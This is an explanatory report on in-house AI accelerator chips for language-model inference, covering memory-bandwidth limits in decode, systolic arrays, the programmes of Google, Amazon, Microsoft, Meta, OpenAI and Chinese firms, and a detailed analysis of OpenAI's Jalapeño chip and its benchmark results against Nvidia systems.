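# In-house AI chips for inference and control over deployed models

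## Running a model and the chips that do it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a very large collection of numbers, called *parameters*, together with a procedure for calculating with them. Most parameters are *weights*, which set how strongly one quantity counts in the calculation of the next. In *training*, a developer runs the model on a large amount of text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions more accurate. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce an output, such as an answer, a summary or a program. Both use *accelerators*, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common are graphics processors (GPUs), of which Nvidia sells the most, but a growing number of companies that build or host models now direct the design of their own accelerators, often with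 inference in mind.

Training uses a lot of energy but mostly happens once, while inference uses energy for as long as anyone uses the model, as Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) point out in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. The usual estimate is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each unit of text in training, and two in inference. Inference therefore matches training in total arithmetic once the model has processed three times as much text as it was trained on. Popular models go well past that point. Even between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, inference accounted for 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning.

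### Prefill and decode

Language models handle text as *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word. Software splits the user's prompt into tokens, and the chip runs them through the model's layers, multiplying them at each one by large tables of weights. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

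In the first phase, *prefill*, the chip processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of them together. In the second phase, *decode*, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, it fetches the weights again and does one multiplication and one addition with each. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, therefore describe prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as inherently limited by memory.

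*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, running on twenty Nvidia H100 GPUs. To produce one token, the chips need about 0.05 milliseconds for the arithmetic and about 27 milliseconds to read the weights from memory, so the arithmetic units are busy 0.2% of the time.

Engineers generalise this with the *roofline model*, which the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to inference. A chip's attainable speed is at most

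min(P, B × I)

where P is its peak arithmetic speed, B its *memory bandwidth* (the bytes it can read per second) and I the number of operations that the task performs on each byte. On the figures in the example, an H100 performs 3,000 trillion operations a second and reads 3 trillion bytes, so it needs about 1,000 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units occupied. Decoding for a single user offers two.

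The standard remedy is *batching*, in which the chip reads each weight once and uses it for many users' tokens. Batching about 500 users at a time would bring the H100 back to full arithmetic speed if it had to read only the weights, but it must also read the *KV cache*. In each layer's *attention* step, the calculation for a new token draws on every earlier token in the conversation. To avoid recomputing all of them, the chip stores two lists of numbers for each, a key and a value. This cache grows with the length of the prompt and the answer, and the chip re-reads it at every step. Each conversation has its own cache, so batching doesn't let users share these reads. The survey therefore classes attention in decode as bandwidth-limited at any batch size. In long conversations, the cache can become larger than the weights.

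The difference between prefill and decode depends on prompt length and batch size. In simulations from *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, prefill waited on memory when prompts were very short (around 64 tokens) or very long, and decode relied more on arithmetic when batches were large. At a batch size of 256, the proposed decode chips were slower than a simulated H100. Still, the gap between the phases is typically wide. According to *FengHuang* (2025), Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, spend the vast majority of their running time in decode, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026).

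Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. The *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) that accelerators carry, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, also became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. Software can partly make up for the slower growth in bandwidth. In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. In the version that OpenAI described in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), one reading of the weights can yield up to eight tokens.

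### GPUs, systolic arrays and kernels

GPUs began as chips for drawing images and became general-purpose chips for doing many calculations at once. Besides thousands of small arithmetic units, a GPU contains a lot of circuitry for scheduling work among them and keeping recently used data close by. A chip with a narrower purpose can omit much of this circuitry. The standard example is the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google put into its data centres in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip.

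The centre of the TPU is a *systolic array*, a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Input numbers then enter from the left and move one cell to the right at every clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing number by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. Finished sums leave at the bottom of each column. The chip therefore reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications, without sending partial sums back to memory. This saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic does. With 65,536 cells each doing a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, the grid peaks at 92 trillion operations a second. Control circuitry took up 2% of the chip, far less than in a GPU. In return, the TPU had only about a dozen instructions,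 and its designers left out any shortcut for tables that consist mostly of zeros.

Nvidia's GPUs have since gained matrix units, so the difference is now one of degree. A systolic array also doesn't solve the memory problem. According to its published specifications, the first TPU needed about 1,350 clock cycles to fetch enough weights from memory to fill the array, but only one cycle to send in a row of inputs. The array therefore sat idle part of the time unless at least 1,350 or so rows used each set of weights. Jouppi and colleagues measured six Google applications. Two of them, convolutional networks of the kind common in image recognition, exceeded that threshold. The other four performed between 64 and 200 operations per byte, and memory speed limited how fast they ran. Those models had at most 100 million weights.

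A model needs software to run on any of these chips. A developer writes the model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, where multiplying two tables of numbers takes one line. A compiler turns that program into instructions for a particular chip. For the most important operations, engineers write *kernels*, low-level programs that each carry out one operation on one type of chip. A kernel for attention, for example, specifies which part of the KV cache goes to which part of the processor, and when to start fetching the next part so that it arrives in time. A kernel tuned for an Nvidia GPU will not work on a TPU, and a new model often needs new kernels even on the same chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that each new family of models still requires new kernels on Jalapeño, the company's own inference chip.

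This work is a large part of what ties developers to a chip. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) attributes Nvidia's historical advantage to its software and its many developers, and reports that Google is eroding that advantage by working with the maintainers of PyTorch and of the main open-source programs for serving models. AI is also making it easier to move models to other chips. OpenAI's coding models helped it achieve high performance on Jalapeño within two months for three open-weight models it had not planned for. On selected parts of one of these models, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts.

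### From designer to user

The *designer* of an accelerator decides the size of its arithmetic units, how much memory it has and how it connects to neighbouring chips. A *co-design partner*, usually Broadcom or Marvell, turns this design into a layout that a factory can make, and contributes ready-made parts such as network links. The *foundry* then makes the circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC of Taiwan does this for Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). In *packaging*, the finished silicon goes onto a common base with stacks of HBM from a *memory maker* such as SK Hynix or Samsung. Tom's Hardware judged packaging a tighter limit on output than wafer production. A *server builder* mounts the packages in racks with power, cooling and networking, and a *data-centre operator* houses and runs them. The *model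 developer* supplies the weights, and the *user* sends the prompt.

Rival chip designs compete for the same manufacturing capacity. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that even Nvidia's older and newer generations compete for much of the same memory, silicon and packaging capacity.

A *merchant chip* is one its designer sells to any buyer, as Nvidia does with its GPUs. A *hyperscaler* is a company with a very large fleet of data centres, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta or Oracle. The *compute provider* is whoever owns or operates the machines a model runs on, and is often a different company from the model's developer. According to *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use.

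### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

The usual unit for comparing fleets of different chips is the *H100-equivalent*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Each of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The unit measures peak compute (P in the roofline formula) but not memory bandwidth (B), which usually limits decode speed. IFP calls Nvidia's H200 "essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100 chip", so the two count the same. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists memory bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes a second for the H200 and 3.35 trillion for the H100, which makes the H200's maximum speed on bandwidth-limited decode 43% higher.

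With Google's newest chips the unit can even reverse the order. The figures that Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give for the company's training chip and its inference chip are these:

| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12,600 trillion | 10,100 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |

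If the 8-bit speeds are in the same proportion, as they usually are, the inference chip counts for a fifth less than the training chip but reads memory about a third faster.

Epoch AI cautions that the conversion to H100-equivalents is approximate and works best for training. In November 2026 it introduced an alternative index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applies the index to chip sales and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A total in H100-equivalents is still a fair guide to the rough size of a fleet, but it is a poor measure of how many tokens the fleet can generate.

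### From the first TPU to the present

Google had discussed building special chips for its data centres since 2006, but had concluded each time that its spare capacity could do the work for almost nothing. It changed its mind in 2013, when it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech on ordinary processors would require it to double its data centres. Jouppi and colleagues recount that the company set a target of ten times the cost-performance of GPUs and had the first TPU designed, built and running within fifteen months. The chip did only inference, and Google bought GPUs for training.

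Later TPUs also handled training, and for years the inference versions of accelerators were mostly scaled-down training chips. As late as January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. That April, Google split its TPU line into a training chip and an inference chip (Tom's Hardware, *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*).

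By then the other big cloud companies had chips as well. Amazon had bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, and Meta and Microsoft had started their own programmes. Tesla had also started a programme to build chips for training, but disbanded the team in 2025. The companies known mainly for their models came last. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI relied almost exclusively on Nvidia until it began using chips from the start-up Cerebras, and in June 2026 it unveiled its own chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. In August Anthropic confirmed that it was looking to build its own chip, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) noted.

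## What makes an accelerator in-house

A company's *in-house chip* is an accelerator whose design it directs and on which it runs AI models or services. Directing the design means deciding how much memory the chip has, which number formats it calculates in, how it connects to neighbouring chips, and when the design is good enough to manufacture. The company can leave the circuit layout to a contractor and the manufacturing to a foundry.

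Whether an accelerator is in-house depends on which company is using it. A TPU is in-house when Google runs its Gemini models on it, but an identical TPU is a supplier's chip when Anthropic runs Claude on it.

For an accelerator to count as in-house, the company's own need to run models must also be a main reason for designing it. Nvidia develops its own language models, the Nemotron family, and runs them on its own GPUs. Without this condition, those GPUs would count as in-house, and the term would no longer distinguish between accelerators.

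### Five tests

In announcements and news reports, "in-house" often suggests that one company holds everything from the circuit to the chatbot. That runs together five things:

- Directing the design: the company decides what the chip must do.
- Owning the chips: it has bought the hardware and can decide whose work runs on it.
- Operating the data centre: its staff control the building, the power and the network.
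- Owning the model served: it holds the weights and the rights to them.
- Keeping the chip from others: no other company can buy the chip or rent time on it.

Only the design test is part of the definition. The other four vary independently from company to company. Oracle, for example, owns accelerators and operates data centres but has chosen not to design an accelerator. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, Oracle builds large clusters from Nvidia's and AMD's chips for customers such as OpenAI, whose contract is reportedly worth $300 billion over five years. OpenAI, by contrast, directs the design of Jalapeño and owns the models that will run on it, but other companies will house the chips.

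The table applies the tests to the main programmes as they stood in late 2026.

| Programme | Directs the design | Owns the chips | Operates the data centre | Owns the model served | Keeps the chip from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU (8t, 8i) | Yes | Except those it sells | Except for those it sells | Gemini yes, customers' models no | No, rents and sells |
| Amazon Trainium, Inferentia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly customers' models | No, rents; sales planned for 2027 |
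| Microsoft Maia 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some; also runs OpenAI's | Mostly, but seeks customers |
| Meta MTIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Yes | Not announced | No, partners do | Yes | So far |
| Anthropic | Planned | No chip yet | No chip yet | Would run Claude | No chip yet |
| Huawei Ascend | Yes | Except those it sells | Except for those it sells | Some | No, sells |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Yes | Except those it sells | Except for those it sells | Some | No |
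| Baidu (Kunlun) | Yes | Except those it sells | Except for those it sells | Some | No |
| ByteDance | Yes, with Broadcom | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### The programmes in late 2026

Only Meta passes all five. Its MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) chips run Meta's models in its own data centres, and Tom's Hardware reports that Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of them for inference on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta announced four more generations, about six months apart. The MTIA 300 trains the models that rank and recommend content, the 400 handles both ranking and generative AI, and the 450 and 500 are specialised for decode. Broadcom is Meta's development partner until 2029. The 300 entered production only in mid-2026 and mass deployment of the 500 is due in late 2027, so the chips Meta designed specifically for generating text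 are mostly still to come.

Microsoft introduced its current chip, Maia 200, in January 2026. Its predecessor, Maia 100, never ran production services at scale. According to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator, claiming better performance per dollar than Amazon*, Maia 200 started in one data-centre region in the central United States, with a second to follow, and its first use was generating synthetic data for Microsoft's own model team. By October the chip was running Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenAI's models, Microsoft's own MAI models and open-source ones, according to a Yahoo Finance report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip As It Works To Reduce Dependence* (2026). Microsoft unveiled the successor, Maia 300, the same month. The company plans multi-gigawatt deployments of Maia chips from 2027 and expects them to become its primary system for inference in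 its own products. (AI companies often measure fleets by power draw; a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Microsoft is also looking for outside users, and IEEE ComSoc mentions reported talks with Anthropic about renting Maia servers.

Amazon's accelerators come from its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with Marvell as a design partner on Trainium. Amazon introduced Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training, but it now offers Trainium for both, and its newest accelerators are all called Trainium. Trainium3 has been generally available since December 2025. A year later Amazon added Trainium3SR. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes it as a chip for fast decode built around SRAM, the quick but bulky memory on the processor itself. When Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025, it was due in late 2026 or early 2027,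 but it has been delayed. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, as expecting the first servers in production in the second half of 2027.

Most known Trainium workloads belong to companies other than Amazon. By October 2025, Anthropic was using about 500,000 Trainium2 chips at one site in Indiana, and OpenAI has agreed to take two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon also runs Bedrock, a service that gives businesses access to many developers' models. Amazon (2026) lists recent additions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. A model offered on Bedrock does not necessarily run on Trainium, because AWS also has a very large number of Nvidia GPUs. In December 2026, Amazon released an open-weight model of its own, Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters.

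Until now outsiders could only rent Trainium inside AWS. According to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that customers kept asking for the chips outside AWS and that Amazon intended to offer them there at the end of 2027. Amazon had prepared for this a year earlier by moving Annapurna out of AWS into a separate organisation with its own profit-and-loss account.

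Google has gone furthest in offering its in-house chips to outside customers. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI developers, trading firms, retailers and universities. Customers can rent TPUs in Google's cloud, buy them for their own data centres, or get them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

The current TPUs are the eighth-generation 8t for training and 8i for inference, although each chip can do both. Google developed them with Google DeepMind and promised to make them generally available by the end of 2026. Engineers matched the 8i's on-chip memory to the size of the KV cache in large reasoning models, as Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Broadcom is said to have co-designed the 8t, and Taiwan's MediaTek to have led work on the 8i, according to heise online's *Google introduces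 two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026). In November Google added the 8tx, for confidential inference, and the 8i Max, which has twice the 8i's arithmetic speed and memory. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, connects the 8i Max to Google's work on increasing how much text Gemini can consider at once.

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a first-generation chip for inference only. According to OpenAI (2026), OpenAI designed the accelerator, Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica handles circuit boards and racks. In June 2026, engineering samples were running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, one of OpenAI's coding models, in the laboratory. The companies planned a first deployment by the end of 2026 in the data centres of Microsoft and other partners. OpenAI's contract with Broadcom, signed in October 2025,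 covers ten gigawatts of accelerators over several years.

Anthropic has a team and a plan to design its own chip, but until that chip exists, Claude depends on hardware that other companies design. On 5 August 2026 a spokesperson told Business Insider that the company would design a processor together with its future language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Anthropic was then recruiting processor designers and specialists in *verification*, which means checking that a design will behave as intended before it is manufactured. One job advertisement describes simulated environments in which Claude would learn to test new designs, with an emphasis on *formal verification*, which looks for flaws under every combination of operating conditions. The Information had earlier reported that Samsung might manufacture the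 chip. Anthropic has not said whether the chip is for inference, but SiliconANGLE thinks it probably is, because running models is often an AI company's largest infrastructure cost.

Of the four Chinese companies in the table, Huawei has the largest programme. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its Ascend 910C. Tom's Hardware reports a target of 600,000 chips for 2026 and a yield, the share of chips that work, of only about 20%. Huawei's cloud runs both the company's own Pangu models and other developers' models on Ascend chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, began with inference for the company's shopping sites, on its 2019 Hanguang 800 chip. Baidu's Kunlun chips also began in the company's own search and cloud business, and in April 2025 Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 of them. Both companies had outside customers for their chips by 2025. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a confirmed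 Broadcom customer but has disclosed much less.

### Hard cases

When Google sells a TPU to Anthropic for a data centre outside Google's control, Google meets only the design test, because someone else owns the chip and runs the data centre, and the model is Anthropic's Claude. Google is then in much the same position as Nvidia after it sells a GPU. If Anthropic instead rents the same TPU in Google's cloud to run Claude, Google both owns and operates the chip. "Claude runs on Google's TPUs" is true in both cases, so it leaves out most of what matters about who controls the machines.

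The use of contractors also makes it harder to say whether a chip is in-house. Broadcom and Marvell together have about 95% of the market for co-designing custom AI chips, and they contribute a good deal of their own technology. Broadcom, for instance, has a method of stacking and joining pieces of silicon that allows a package with up to twelve stacks of HBM, and it makes the switches that connect the chips. One could therefore argue that a chip such as Jalapeño is as much Broadcom's as OpenAI's.

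But OpenAI chose the architecture to suit its own kernels and the way it serves its models. Google's control over its chip design is clearer. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that MediaTek joined Broadcom as a design partner for the eighth generation. A company that can give part of its next chip to a different contractor is directing the design, though it may still be unable to build the chip alone. It also replaces some of its dependence on Nvidia with dependence on a contractor that works for its competitors too.

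A company that requests changes to a chip has less control over it than the company that directs its design. OpenAI asked Microsoft for changes to Maia 200, and Tom's Hardware reports that these made the chip's simulations unstable and, together with staff turnover, delayed it by about six months. Although OpenAI's models now run on Maia 200, it is still Microsoft's in-house chip because Microsoft decided which requests to accept and what to build.

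Huawei's Ascend is an in-house chip when Huawei uses it and a merchant chip when other companies buy it, and a single production line can supply both uses. Google and Amazon are moving toward the same position, having designed chips for their own data centres before offering them for sale. For their chips, the share the designer keeps is more informative than either label.

Some accelerators are neither GPUs nor in-house chips. The US start-up Cerebras makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer, with large amounts of SRAM on it. OpenAI uses Cerebras systems for fast responses, but as a supplier's chips, not its own. Cerebras also runs other developers' models on its hardware as a service, but the service is a way of selling the hardware. Cambricon, a Chinese company that designs accelerators for sale, belongs in the same group. An AI company can therefore reduce its use of Nvidia without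 having an in-house chip. A chip's technology doesn't determine whether it is in-house, since Amazon's Trainium3SR, which is in-house, also relies on SRAM for fast decode.

### Why companies design their own chips

Companies most often design their own accelerators to save money. A company that buys an Nvidia GPU pays Nvidia's profit margin, which Xie and colleagues count among the "huge markups" of merchant vendors. A company with its own design still pays a contractor, a foundry and a memory maker, but it can keep the rest of what it would have paid Nvidia. Amazon told investors that customers who used its custom chips saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although this total includes savings from Graviton, a general-purpose processor.

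Companies' cost figures are hard to interpret without knowing what they compare. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told investors in September 2026 that Google offers 80% better price-performance for inference, presenting this as an advantage over other providers. Vahdat describes 80% as the TPU 8i's improvement over Google's previous TPU. That improvement does not show how the chip compares with Nvidia's.

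Power has become almost as prominent. Vahdat writes that in data centres "power, not just chip supply, is a binding constraint". If a site's power is capped, a chip that produces more tokens per megawatt lets the operator sell more, even if the chip is no cheaper. Google advertises up to twice the performance per watt of its previous generation. Microsoft says Maia 300 will produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than leading GPU systems.

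The companies also want chips that fit their models. A merchant chip may have more memory than a model needs, so the buyer pays for idle memory, or less, so the model has to be spread over more chips. A developer that knows what its next models will need can design a chip to avoid both problems. Anthropic has said it plans to do this, and it explains why Google's chip designers work with DeepMind.

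However, the advantage depends on a forecast, because hardware takes much longer to develop than software. Google says it had to anticipate the demand for inference several years before the 8i appeared. A chip that fits today's models closely could suit their successors badly. OpenAI has shortened the delay, taking Jalapeño from initial design to *tape-out* (the point at which a finished design goes to the factory) in nine months with help from its own models. It also designed the chip to run language models in general, so the chip fits any particular model less closely but is more likely to suit later ones.

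Supply is a harder motive to assess. Meta describes its chips as part of an effort to diversify its sources of hardware, and demand exceeds what anyone can install. Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as fast. But in-house chips need the same advanced packaging at TSMC as Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia has secured about 60% of that capacity, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%, according to Tom's Hardware. Working with Broadcom gives a hyperscaler access to Broadcom's share as well as Nvidia's, which protects it if Nvidia sends its chips elsewhere but does not increase total packaging capacity.

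The Chinese companies design their own chips mainly to secure supply. US export controls limit which Nvidia chips they can buy, so a domestic design can be worth having even if it is slower, more expensive to make, or both.

Finally, an in-house chip helps in negotiations. OpenAI is unusually open about this. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, calls Jalapeño a credible alternative to the accelerators that OpenAI gets from partners, and writes that a choice of suppliers helps it "maintain pricing discipline as market conditions change". A believable threat to switch can lower the price of every Nvidia chip OpenAI still uses. A programme could therefore pay for itself while supplying only a small part of the company's computing power, so the existence of an in-house chip is weak evidence of how much work the company intends to move to it.

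### What they will go on buying from Nvidia

None of the US companies in the table plans to stop using Nvidia's chips. AWS intends to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. At a pace of one accelerator every 14 seconds, it would install about 4.5 million of all kinds in that time, so Nvidia would supply a little under half by number. This share is rough, because the pace may rise and one chip can do several times the work of another, but it suggests that even an established in-house programme is far from replacing Nvidia.

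Companies that design their own chips still use Nvidia's for different reasons. Cloud companies have customers who ask for Nvidia's hardware, often because their software already runs on it. Garman said in an interview quoted in Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025) that Trainium was best for some uses and Nvidia's GPUs for others, and that AWS wanted to offer both. Google also rents out Nvidia GPUs alongside its TPUs. Meta has no cloud customers on that scale, but it uses Nvidia's chips to train its most advanced models. Its own MTIA chips train the smaller models that rank and recommend content, and they also handle inference in very large volumes. In February 2026, Meta agreed to buy millions more chips from Nvidia in a deal reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars.

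Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company will keep buying from Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI's suppliers include Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras for chips, and Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and CoreWeave for data-centre capacity. Friar says OpenAI's policy is to use premium systems where capability matters most and cheaper ones where volume matters most.

Amazon is designing its next chip, Trainium4, to work alongside Nvidia's. The chip will support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for high-speed connections between chips. Amazon says this will let it put GPU and Trainium servers in racks of the same design.

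## What a chip designed for inference saves, and who can afford one

A company that designs its own accelerator spends hundreds of millions of dollars before the first chip runs. It recovers the money only if its chips generate tokens more cheaply than those it could have bought, and if it uses enough of them. OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best available test of both conditions, because OpenAI has published the chip's specifications, its results against Nvidia's systems and much about how it was designed.

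### The lower limit on decode time

The roofline formula can also give the shortest time in which a chip can complete one step of decode:

time per step ≥ max(bytes moved / B, operations / P)

As before, B is memory bandwidth and P is peak arithmetic speed. The chip can calculate with some weights while it fetches the next ones, so the slower of the two limits its speed.

For example, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) each. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, meaning that its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. Generating each token uses only about 32 billion parameters, so the hardware has to read 16 GB of weights instead of the full 500 GB.

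OpenAI presented Jalapeño's specifications in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers. ServeTheHome lists 216 GiB of HBM (about 232 GB), a memory bandwidth of 15.4 trillion bytes a second and a peak of 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations a second. At that bandwidth, one chip would need 1.04 milliseconds to read 32 billion 4-bit parameters, which take up 16 GB. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, would take about 0.005 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth is the tighter limit by a factor of more than 200.

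Storing the 500 GB model takes at least three chips, though. If they share the reading equally, the limit drops to 0.35 milliseconds per token, or to 0.13 milliseconds with the eight chips of a single Jalapeño tray. OpenAI's fastest measured time was 1.44 milliseconds per token, four times the limit for three chips and eleven times the limit for eight.

Most of that time is therefore not spent reading weights. The chips have to exchange partial results within each layer before they can start the next. Kimi K2.5 has about 60 layers, so 1.44 milliseconds leaves 24 microseconds for each, and waiting even a few microseconds per exchange matters a great deal. OpenAI acknowledged the same gap for larger systems at Hot Chips. If bandwidth were the only limit, 128 Jalapeño chips could give each user 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second without speculative decoding. The real system is well below that because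 data takes long paths, cores compete for the same memory, and they wait for one another to finish.

The example also covers only one user and ignores the KV cache. In a large batch, different users' tokens use different experts, so the chips read most of the 500 GB at every step. Eight chips would need at least 4 milliseconds for that, but each step would produce a token for every user in the batch. Larger batches therefore make answers cheaper but slower, and a good inference chip reduces this tradeoff.

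### How Jalapeño reduces the waiting

Jalapeño's designers focused on reducing the delays. In a GPU, requests for data pass through a complicated memory system that all the cores share. Jalapeño instead gives each group of cores its own slice of HBM with a short path to it, and the software places weights and KV cache in the right slice beforehand. A dedicated network handles the most common exchanges between cores, and a slower general one carries the rest. Like Google's TPU, Jalapeño does its arithmetic in a systolic array. According to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, this array can also process smaller tables of numbers than a TPU's can, so it loses less speed when a model's tables don't fill it.

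In most accelerators, the program moves each piece of data into place. Jalapeño's cores instead have a cache and try to fetch data before they need it. This avoids some fixed waiting times, but it makes the chip's behaviour harder to predict and its kernels harder to tune. OpenAI deals with this by having its coding model Codex search for a good fetching pattern for each size of table, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

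Perhaps OpenAI's most surprising choice was to use the same Jalapeño chips for both prefill and decode. Operators of Nvidia and AMD GPUs often gain a lot by giving each phase its own pool of chips, and researchers have proposed separate chip designs for the two. OpenAI decided against separating them because the mix of work changes. If users start sending longer prompts, requests queue for the prefill chips while decode chips sit idle. Separate pools also have to send each conversation's KV cache across the network. Each Jalapeño chip instead switches off the parts that the current phase doesn't need. Shan and colleagues still think separate pools can do better where demand is large, stable and predictable.

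A rack holds 128 of the chips, and a second rack beside it holds the ordinary processors that manage them. The two racks together draw roughly 160 kilowatts. Up to 16 of the chip racks, with 2,048 chips in total, can share one high-speed network.

### OpenAI's August 2026 tests

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis maintains. It ran three open-weight models, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and compared the results with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300. It then divided each system's throughput, counting both prompt and answer tokens, by the rated power of its chips: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. The table lists Jalapeño's figure first.

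| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per rated kilowatt | Shortest time for a whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 against 44,960 | 1.03 s against 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 against 11,781 | 1.65 s against 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 against 11,862 | 1.56 s against 5.31 s |

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the GB300 and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. It took 1.56 seconds to finish a Kimi K2.5 request, and nearly all of that time went to decode, which generated a thousand tokens at 1.44 milliseconds each. The GB300 took 3.8 times as long per token. Its published memory bandwidth is 8 trillion bytes a second, about half of Jalapeño's, so bandwidth per chip explains only a factor of 1.9. The rest comes from shorter delays or from spreading the model over more chips.

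The throughput figures are divided by rated power, which makes a large difference to them. Multiplying them by the ratings gives about 12,700 tokens a second for each Jalapeño chip on Kimi K2.5 and 16,600 for each GB300, so the GB300 produces 30% more per chip. It also produces 20% more on DeepSeek R1. Jalapeño is ahead per chip only on GPT-OSS, where it produces about 11% more than the older GB200.

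Shan and colleagues report that data-centre power, rather than budget or floor space, limits OpenAI. The company therefore has a good reason to judge chips by output per watt. A company with spare power but not enough chips would care more about output per chip and the price of each one.

A chip's power rating is also only a rough guide to the power it uses. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts in these tests, so comparing chips by their ratings understates its efficiency relative to Nvidia's chips, unless those also ran well below their ratings. The ratings leave out the network switches and the processors that manage the chips. With those included, a Jalapeño system needs about 1,250 watts per chip. In its own comparison, SemiAnalysis used the total power a site draws from the grid, and Jalapeño outperformed Blackwell at almost every combination of speed and throughput.

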